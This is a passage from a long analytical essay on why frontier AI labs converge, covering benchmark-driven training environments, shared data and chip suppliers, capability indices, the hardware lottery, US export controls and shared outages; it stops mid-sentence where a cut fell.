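Two labs that choose projects by the same benchmark scores tend to favour similar projects, even if neither knows what the other is doing. They aren't causally independent, because the benchmark influences both. They may also miss the same problems. For example, any lab that relied on MiniMax's original benchmarks could have overlooked the same weakness in a mixed attention design.

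### From test to training target

SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it hasn't seen. Training on those 500 problems would be cheating, but a lab can collect thousands of bugs from other projects. It can then give the model a workspace where it can edit and run the code, and reward it when the tests pass. Researchers call this combination of task, workspace and grader a reinforcement-learning environment.

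The lab has copied the form of the benchmark's questions, though not the questions themselves. The model practises on bugs that somebody has already fixed, in projects with good tests. It gets no practice at deciding whether a feature is worth building, because no automatic test can grade that. A second lab that wants a better score on the same benchmark will probably build much the same environments.

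Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that, from what he hears, every company has a team that produces new environments and adds them to the training mix. He thought researchers inadvertently took ideas from benchmarks. He suggested this could explain why models did so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

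Sutskever compared the models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He contrasted this student with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Patel said that the human researchers are the ones gaming the reward. Neither offered measurements, and models have improved a great deal since then.

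Benchmarks can influence pretraining too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The method ranks a sample of documents by similarity, trains a simple classifier to recognise the top 10%, runs it over the whole collection, and by default keeps the best-scoring tenth of the text. If two labs filtered different collections using the same benchmarks, their training data would become more alike.

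Such preparation is legitimate, but it makes comparisons misleading. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Newer models seemed to make better use of their training compute than older ones. This advantage disappeared when every model was given the same practice on relevant tasks before testing, so on that exam it had come mostly from better preparation rather than better methods.

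Outsiders can rarely tell how well a lab has prepared its model for a test. They can't even check whether the questions leaked into the training data, since that requires access to the data. According to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models.

### Suppliers that serve several labs

Labs pay outside companies for some of their training material. These companies recruit programmers, doctors, lawyers and other people to write tasks, rate answers and help build environments. According to press reports from 2025, several of the main suppliers worked for rival labs at the same time.

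| Supplier | What it sells | Reported customers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Human ratings, expert-written data, environments | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta |
| Mercor | Tasks and grading by professionals | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| Scale AI | Labelled data and human ratings | Google and OpenAI until that summer; Meta |
| Mechanize | Programming environments | Anthropic |

TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Surge had earned about $1.2 billion in 2024. It also cited a report in The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

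Scale AI lost important customers after Meta, another customer, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025 and hired its chief executive. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year but now intended to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale. Rivals worried that Meta could learn about their research through Scale. A lab's orders for training data show what it is trying to teach its models, so a supplier to four frontier labs knows a good deal about all their plans, even if it never shares one lab's plans with another.

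Labs that share a supplier can still get different data, because each can write its own instructions and pay for exclusive use of the results. But the supplier may assign the same people to several labs' projects, train them with similar guidelines and reuse its software. If those people tend to prefer long, confident answers, every lab that trains on their ratings will push its model in that direction. Customer lists don't show how much the workers, guidelines and software overlap between labs, and contracts change quickly.

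Some suppliers of practice tasks also write benchmarks. In 2025 Scale published SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, and Mercor published APEX, which tests professional work. A lab could therefore buy practice tasks from the company that wrote the test. Even if that company keeps the test questions apart from the practice tasks, both may reflect its ideas about good work.

### Whether research has narrowed

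If benchmarks steer research, researchers should focus on what the popular ones measure. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) looked for this in researchers' choice of datasets and found that those working on a given task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. The study covered 43,140 AI papers from 2015 to 2020, according to Koch's 2023 summary, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*.

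In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) draw on interviews and computational analysis to argue that benchmarking created the conditions for deep learning to dominate. They credit deep learning with great achievements, but think the resulting monoculture has kept AI from solving old problems, such as how to explain what a system does.

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022, first posted in 2020) studied research topics instead of datasets. They used software to sort AI preprints by topic, measured how evenly the papers were spread, and found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than purely academic ones, concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and compute, and had more influence on other researchers.

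Companies may have narrowed their research for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Klinger and colleagues note that a company that keeps an alternative technology alive gets only part of the benefit, as happens when rivals imitate quickly. Their figures don't show how much of the narrowing came from this and how much came from public benchmark scores.

Both studies describe a period before ChatGPT. The newest follow-up, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, it compares the words and technical terms in pairs of papers from the same discipline, scoring their distance as 0 if they use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have none in common. The average distance hardly changed in mathematics and physics, but in computer science it fell at a nearly steady rate throughout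 the decade, slowing slightly after 2021. The paper attributes the fall to researchers concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

Some of the fall in diversity could come from changes in how people write. In biomedicine, much of an apparent loss of diversity came from standard passages about licences and authors' roles. In computer science, the share of papers that follow one common seven-section layout has risen from 1% to 19%. Bekkerman and colleagues looked at the most common terms in computer science and concluded that the topics themselves had also become more similar, but they didn't correct for standard passages in that field.

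These studies support the claim that researchers have crowded into fewer areas. They are much weaker evidence about frontier labs, which publish only part of their work and whose researchers may differ from university researchers in important ways. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared how academic and company researchers treat papers and code, and found that their practices still differ greatly. Mixed teams worked more like the companies.

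### Many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer rank them, and a new test may be so hard that older models all score zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale used to measure several of the catch-up times above, lets people compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that model *m* will score

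score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(*b*)(*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*))])

on benchmark *b*. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 12%.

A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce the known scores. Models that took more than one test make it possible to put all the scores on one scale. Suppose an old model took an easy test, a new model took a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's results show how the tests compare in difficulty, and so how the new model compares with the old one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of all possible combinations.

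Epoch AI scores models in arbitrary units, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to its figures from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 162 in June.

The single number predicts scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues report that the formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.81). They fitted the formula to these same scores, which makes the fit look slightly better than it is. In a simpler check that doesn't need the formula, Epoch AI ranked models on each of a set of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The correlation was nearly as high between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between tests of the same kind.

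Another technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Epoch AI found that one such sum captured about half the variation in its data, and that all the heavily weighted benchmarks had positive weights. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and reports a share of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five. For people taking batteries of mental tests, the share is usually 40–60%.

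Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Two skills can be unrelated inside the models and still have correlated scores if labs improve both every year. If the yearly improvement contributes four times as much variance to each score as everything else does, and the rest is unrelated, the correlation will be 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A general factor is therefore much more informative when it appears among models from the same year.

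### General ability or common targets

Epoch AI's essay on the index describes two worlds that would both produce benchmark scores like these. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a lab that improves it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and labs have to work on each one because customers want a model that can do a bit of everything.

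If benchmarks measure one underlying ability, any lab that finds a way to raise it will do well on every sensible benchmark, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't matter much. That fits the view that labs converge because they face the same problem. If benchmarks measure separate abilities, models have similar strengths because their makers have worked on similar sets of benchmarks. Different benchmarks would have produced different models, and perhaps different methods.

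After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a hint of separate abilities. The next pattern in the data combined good results at using software and doing office tasks with poor results on images and the hardest mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all Anthropic's, and the five that fitted it least were all OpenAI's.

This pattern was small and only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's interest in coding agents. Ho and colleagues saw something similar when they compared predicted with actual scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and often worse on a test involving images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If one ability determined every score, labs would find it hard to specialise like this.

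Reasoning models also offer some evidence for a single ability, though it is ambiguous. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since they arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. One change in method seems to have helped with many tests at once, but labs were also adding more kinds of practice task over the same period. Ho and colleagues also warn that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, the areas where reinforcement learning works best.

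Krakauer finds that the general factor weakened with these models. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released after September 2024. We would expect such a drop if labs had started to specialise, but the later group contains only four models, too few to confirm that anything changed.

The best experiment on the question gives every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 open models on each of 24 benchmarks. They then trained a separate copy of every model on practice questions for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and ranked the models again.

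They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without practice, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks ordered about 76% of pairs the same way. With practice, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation.

This experiment is good evidence that models differ in a general capacity to learn, and that unequal preparation hides some of the difference. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and it isn't surprising that a network 200 times larger learns nearly everything better. We can't tell from this experiment whether the same would hold among frontier models, which are all very large. The experiment also shows how much preparation affects the rankings that people normally see.

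In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 open models and found that one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted the data best. The general factor rose reliably with model size. But better performance on one benchmark sometimes went with worse performance on another, which a single ability can't explain. Many of the models were modified versions of a few originals, although the researchers tried to correct for this.

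These results suggest that training a larger model well improves it at most things, and that labs then add a lot of practice on specific tasks. How much each contributes at the frontier is unknown. Labs could also share targets without benchmarks. If most customers want help with programming, every lab will work on it whether or not anyone publishes a score.

### One goal, many routes

A defender of benchmarks can reply that benchmarks set a goal and leave the method open. Anyone with a better idea can prove it, including people leading researchers don't take seriously. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had recommended keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online and competed over it for years, and this approach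 worked.

The standard example is ImageNet, a contest in recognising what photographs show. In 2012 most entrants used hand-designed features, but a Toronto team that included Sutskever entered a deep neural network. The network's five guesses missed the correct label on about 15% of pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Without a public score, neural-network researchers might have needed years to persuade their colleagues.

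Entrants could use any method, and the contest helped neural networks win when they were unpopular. But within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to them. A benchmark can help a new method get attention and also make everyone adopt it faster once it wins. It does less for a method that needs several years of work before it beats the best existing one, which is LeCun's complaint.

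Labs also have private tests. OpenAI has checked whether its models can reproduce code changes its own staff made, and Anthropic has tested Claude on the take-home exam it gives performance engineering applicants. Tests like these can push labs in different directions, since each company has its own code and its own idea of a good engineer. They also help a lab notice when training for a public benchmark has raised the score without improving much else. Outsiders can't tell how much weight labs give private tests when the results conflict with a public ranking.

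### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Epoch AI proposes finding a test of something unusual that no lab has prepared for, and checking whether the general factor predicts the results. If it does, models probably share a real general ability. But nobody outside the labs has seen a model's training data, so outsiders can't know what is unusual for it. People also pay more attention to tests that the best models fail, so the well-known tests aren't a fair sample.

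An experiment could partly solve this problem. Researchers could write pairs of new tests for equally obscure skills and publish one test from each pair, chosen by coin toss. A year later, they would give both tests to the labs' new models. If scores had risen by 20 points on the published tests and by 8 on the secret ones, about 12 of the 20 points would be due to the labs aiming at the published tests. The researchers would have to prevent the labs from recording the secret questions when the models answered them.

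Labs could test the single-ability explanation further by training two copies of the same pretrained model with equal compute, leaving programming tasks out of one copy's reinforcement learning, and comparing the two on law, medicine and planning. If programming practice makes a model better at law, the explanation gains support. If it helps only with programming, labs have to train each skill separately, and their choice of skills matters a great deal.

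To find out whether shared targets also make labs' methods alike, researchers would need to see what labs do after a benchmark becomes popular. They could compare the practice tasks each lab added, the suppliers it bought them from and the projects it stopped. Very different environments at labs with the same targets but different suppliers would support the defender's reply. If the environments were nearly the same, the benchmark would have influenced the labs' methods as well as their targets.

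## How common chips and cloud providers limit the choice of method

A lab that compares two ideas by their benchmark scores usually gives each the same amount of chip time. An idea that runs slowly on the lab's chips gets less training in that time and tends to score worse, even if it might do well on another machine. Nearly all frontier labs use chips that are best at the same kind of arithmetic, so they may reject the same ideas without copying one another.

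### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of its day, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including LeCun's early networks for recognising images. But they had to run them on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which handle varied instructions well but are inefficient at huge numbers of identical multiplications. Most of the specialised AI machines of the time suited logic programs, then the dominant kind of AI, as did the popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog.

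In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics processors (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and animation, happened to be good at training neural networks. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learnt to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same problem with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker thought AI chips would make the lottery worse because they speed up mainstream methods more than others. The essay cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

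Capsule networks might not have succeeded even on better-suited chips. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have worked on other hardware. Neural networks are a convincing example of an idea held back by hardware only because the right hardware eventually came along.

### Why the chips suit transformers

AI chips are most efficient when they multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. To multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, a chip does about 2*n*³ additions and multiplications but only has to move 3*n*² numbers to and from memory, for the two matrices and their product. That is about 2*n*/3 operations per number moved, a ratio that grows with the size of the matrices. Adding two lists of numbers takes one operation for every three numbers moved, however long the lists are.

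The number of operations a program does per byte of data matters because chips calculate much faster than they fetch data. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many labs used in 2023 and 2024, can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on one-byte numbers but can move only 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A program has to do about 590 operations per byte to keep the chip fully busy. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each about 900 by 900, is enough to do this, while adding two lists of numbers would use only about 0.06% of the chip's speed.

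Transformers were designed partly to suit the hardware. They do most of their calculation as large matrix multiplications, and in training they process all the tokens of a passage at once, whereas the recurrent networks they replaced had to process tokens one at a time. The transformer's inventors presented this parallel processing as one of its main advantages, and their larger model beat earlier translation systems after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs.

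A made-up example shows how this can decide a comparison. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and two methods that would reach the same quality. Training time is

operations needed / (number of chips × top speed × share of top speed reached).

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of top speed reached | 40% | 10% |
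| Training time | 58 days | 116 days |

Method B needs half as many operations as method A but performs them at a quarter of the speed, so it takes twice as long. A will look better if the lab gives each method 58 days, because B will be only half trained, but B will look better if each gets the same number of operations. Both comparisons seem fair. Because the lab pays for chip time, it is right to choose A for now, but on a chip that ran both methods at 40% of its top speed, B would take only 29 days.

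Better software could also help B, which has to reach only half of A's rate to catch up. But engineers put most of their effort into popular methods. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention, a program that made attention much faster on GPUs by moving less data, without changing the results. This raised the speed that every alternative to attention had to beat.

Hardware can influence a method even when it doesn't eliminate it, because researchers have adapted some alternatives to the chips. In 2023, Albert Gu and Dao introduced Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. For Mamba-2, in 2024, they restricted the arithmetic so that it could run mainly as matrix multiplication, which made the core layer two to eight times as fast. Nvidia and IBM have since built models that mix Mamba-2 layers with attention.

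*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to transformers and suggests that text diffusion may be a neglected alternative. A text-diffusion model drafts many words at once and refines them over several passes. Google showed an experimental one in May 2025. Text diffusion isn't a very good example, because most of these models are built on transformers and run well on GPUs.

Methods also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can direct hardware design, and that a field's dominant approach shapes its tools. Google designed TPUs for neural networks, and Nvidia gave the H100 a feature called the Transformer Engine. Hooker notes that a new chip takes two or three years to develop and pays off only if its use lasts more than three years, so designers prefer to build for established methods. Transformers and AI chips now work well together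 partly because each has been adapted to the other.

### Who uses which chips

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from TPUs. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

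Owners rent much of this compute to others. The table combines estimates, company announcements and press reports, and includes contracts for chips that suppliers have not yet delivered. Trainium is Amazon's AI chip, and Ascend is Huawei's.

| Lab | Chips | Main providers | Chip or cloud companies that have invested in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly Nvidia; also Trainium, AMD and its own chip | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia |
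| Anthropic | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia, AMD | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Google | Mostly TPU | Itself | None |
| Meta | Mostly Nvidia; some AMD | Mostly itself | None |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Itself | Nvidia |
| Main Chinese labs | Nvidia, including versions made for China; Ascend | Chinese clouds and data centres abroad | Alibaba, in Moonshot and Zhipu |

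Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until early 2025, and OpenAI later signed a $38 billion deal to use Nvidia chips at Amazon (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced that OpenAI would also use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. (Companies now measure such deals by the electricity the chips draw.) In November, OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips from TensorWave for six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

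OpenAI may soon use chips from its rival Google too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) cites one unnamed person, who said the final terms weren't known. OpenAI is also developing its own chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom. Richard Ho, who leads the chip team, previously worked on Google's TPUs, so this alternative to Nvidia also draws on experience from another frontier lab.

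Anthropic uses the broadest mix of chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. Anthropic says the software took years to build. In July, Anthropic agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD capacity (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). It also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, a rival lab.

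These contracts don't show which chips a lab used to train a particular model. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database lists the training hardware for only 38% of notable closed models. A lab may train a model on one kind of chip and run it for customers on another. OpenAI described its Trainium capacity as supporting services such as Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents, as well as other advanced workloads. OpenAI's wider mix of chips could therefore have little effect on how it trains its models.

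### Suppliers as shareholders

Several suppliers have invested in more than one lab. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, according to *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension* (Belkhit, 2026). Amazon was to invest in stages, with $35 billion subject to conditions. Amazon is also a large shareholder in Anthropic. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

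Much of this money goes back to the suppliers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists the terms from Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale. Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033, about $114.5 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. It owes these sums, about $269 billion in all, even if it uses less capacity. Amazon has also offered up to $15 billion in further financing, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity.

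OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by the market newsletter AIStockWire, puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Some of the amounts in the tally are upper limits rather than firm commitments, so OpenAI may end up spending much less.

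Such commitments make it more expensive to switch to a method that needs different hardware. In LeCun's terms, they raise *c*, the cost of deviating. A lab that found a better method for an unusual chip would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for the old ones. A new company with such a method would also find it harder to raise money from chip and cloud companies, which prefer to back their own customers.

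But the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for compute and let it run what it likes. It could replace transformers without breaching the contracts, provided that the new method ran well on the same chips. The investors' formal power is limited too. The shares Google bought in March carry no votes, and the agreements cap its stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, although either investor can waive its own cap.

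Shared suppliers could also pass information between labs. Anthropic warned in the filing that its cloud providers, which compete with it, might "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. A competitor that knows how many chips a lab wants, and when, could use this to guess the size of the lab's next training run. Chip orders would reveal much less about the lab's data or graders, and there is no public evidence that a lab has learnt a training method this way.

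### Similar models on different chips

Google uses methods similar to those of labs that train on Nvidia's chips, which suggests that those chips are not the main reason for the similarity. Google has trained its Gemini models on TPUs from the start, with its own software and chip designers, and describes recent versions as transformers with a mixture of experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, are also mixture-of-experts transformers, but OpenAI trained them on Nvidia's H100. Anthropic uses both kinds of chip and also builds large language models.

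The comparison is good evidence that no single supplier's chips explain the similarity. It is weaker evidence against the hardware lottery in general, because TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs all have special circuits for multiplying matrices. If those circuits favour transformers, they do so at every lab. A stronger test would be to train a frontier model on a very different kind of chip, such as the brain-inspired "neuromorphic" chips that Hooker mentions, but nobody has enough of them to do so.

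The labs' chips may soon differ even less. Parekh's newsletter *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026) reports that Oracle will be the first large cloud company other than Google to rent out TPUs, and that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments are tied to TPUs. If OpenAI also buys TPUs, most of the leading American labs will have access to both main kinds of chip.

Using several kinds of chip makes a lab less dependent on any one supplier, but might make its methods more conventional. A lab that wants to run the same model on four kinds of chip has a reason to avoid any operation that runs badly on one of them, and to favor large matrix multiplications, which run well on all four.

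### What export controls changed

US export controls provide a better test because they changed the chips available to some labs and not to others. In October 2022, the United States stopped sales to China of chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. A year later, the government tightened the rules to cover the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but slightly faster memory.

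DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers described in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) how they had worked around the chips' limits:

- They avoided splitting each layer's calculation among several chips during training, because that needs a great deal of traffic over the slowed links.
- They did most of the heavy calculation with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the data to be moved.
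- They limited which experts each token could use. V3 picks eight experts per token from 256, which the engineers had spread over eight machines, but all eight experts had to be on at most four of the machines. This cut the traffic between machines.
- They used latent attention, which stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80.

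Some of these changes are better evidence of the effect of export controls than others. Avoiding split layers is the clearest response to the H800's slow links, but it changes how the training program runs, not the model's design. The limit on experts does change the model, but it mainly reduces traffic between machines, where connections are slow for American labs too.

Labs with better chips have also tried hard to save memory. Shazeer, then at Google, proposed a way to shrink attention's stored data in 2019, long before the export controls. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a mixture of experts and restrict attention to nearby tokens in every other layer. Mistral adopted latent attention even though it could buy unrestricted chips. Every lab that serves millions of users has a reason to save memory, though export controls may have made Chinese labs look for savings sooner or harder.

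StepFun, an AI company in Shanghai, provides more direct evidence that particular chips can shape a design. When a model writes an answer, latent attention as DeepSeek uses it does about 512 operations for each byte it reads from memory. This suits the H800, which, like the H100, needs about 590 operations per byte to stay fully busy. The H20 needs only about 74, so calculation becomes the bottleneck on that chip. In 2025, StepFun designed a form of attention for its Step-3 model that does about 128 operations per byte, saying that this suited a wider range of chips, including cheaper ones. The two Chinese labs chose different forms of attention partly because they had different chips in mind.

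Huawei went further with Pangu Pro MoE, a model it designed for its Ascend chips and released in 2025. An ordinary mixture of experts may send many tokens to experts on the same chip, which leaves other chips idle. Huawei divided 64 experts into eight groups and sent every token to one expert in each group. With the groups spread evenly over the chips, each chip gets the same amount of work. An anonymous analysis later alleged that Huawei had derived the model from one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied this, and in either case the hardware was a reason to group the experts.

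All these models are still transformers that predict the next token. The controls seem to have affected the parts and settings of Chinese models without pushing any leading lab to a different basic method. One reason may be that the restricted chips were still designed to multiply matrices, so transformers kept their advantage.

Chinese labs also found it hard to stop using Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training while still using Ascend to run the model. A lab's tested software and its engineers' experience make it hard to switch chips even when the government wants it to.

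### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing limits on shipping chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule, says that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The requirement applies worldwide. Data centres that already provided such compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires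 licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For the H100 that is about 1,980 × 8, or 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as a single unit count together towards the threshold.

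DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster about 2.7 times this size. Training took roughly two months, so a lab just under the threshold would have needed about five months for the same run, if nothing else slowed it down. Today's frontier models need far more compute than V3 did.

The rule offers a test of how much chips matter, because some Chinese labs rent a lot of compute abroad and others rent little. If chips shape methods, the labs that lose rented Nvidia chips should change their designs more than the others over the next year or two, probably towards ones that suit Ascend. If they keep the same designs and just release smaller models or release them later, the rule will have reduced how much they can build without changing their methods. The comparison will be rough, because BIS may grant licences and nobody outside the labs knows exactly how much each one rents.

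### Shared outages and shortages

Labs that share suppliers can fail together even if their methods have nothing in common. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. The fault was unrelated to how OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models.

A small risk of a shared outage can cause more simultaneous downtime than larger risks of separate outages. Suppose two services are each down 0.1% of the time, independently of each other. Both will be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If both also depend on a cloud company that is down 0.05% of the time, they will be down together for more than four hours a year.

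Labs can also affect each other without sharing a supplier. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT had a long outage, and Claude and the search service Perplexity also had problems. Some reporters suspected that ChatGPT's users had rushed to the other services and overloaded them, though the companies didn't confirm it.

Outages like these are easy to notice, and a customer can guard against them by choosing two labs that use different clouds. That wouldn't help with errors the models share.

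Some faults in shared infrastructure are harder to notice. In August and September 2025, Claude gave worse answers to some users, and Anthropic traced part of the problem to a bug in the compiler for TPUs, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes corrupted the step in which the model picks its next token. The same model could therefore work properly on one kind of chip and badly on another. Two labs that used the same compiler in the same way could both have had this fault, even if their models were very different.

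Shortages last longer than outages and affect more labs. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their main AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory used with those chips. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* that the filing describes Anthropic's dependence on a small group of chip and memory suppliers, mostly in East Asia. Renting from several clouds gives a lab little protection if TSMC stops production.

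China's supply chain is only partly separate. Huawei now has most of its chips made in China, but in 2025 the research firm TechInsights found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

Labs also depend on one another for computing capacity. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, according to Zinner. SpaceXAI, a rival, could then take back a large amount of compute within a few months.

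A long shortage could influence methods as well as output. If memory became much more expensive, every lab would have a stronger reason to adopt designs that use less of it, and the quickest way would be to copy one that someone else had published.

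## How much of each lab's method is its own

Because labs copy one another, buy similar chips and aim at the same tests, a lab that regularly gets more ability than the others from the same amount of compute is probably doing something they don't. Outsiders can use this gap to estimate roughly how much of a lab's method is its own, even when they can't see the method.

### Separating compute from method

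Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison with 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. They estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. They then fitted

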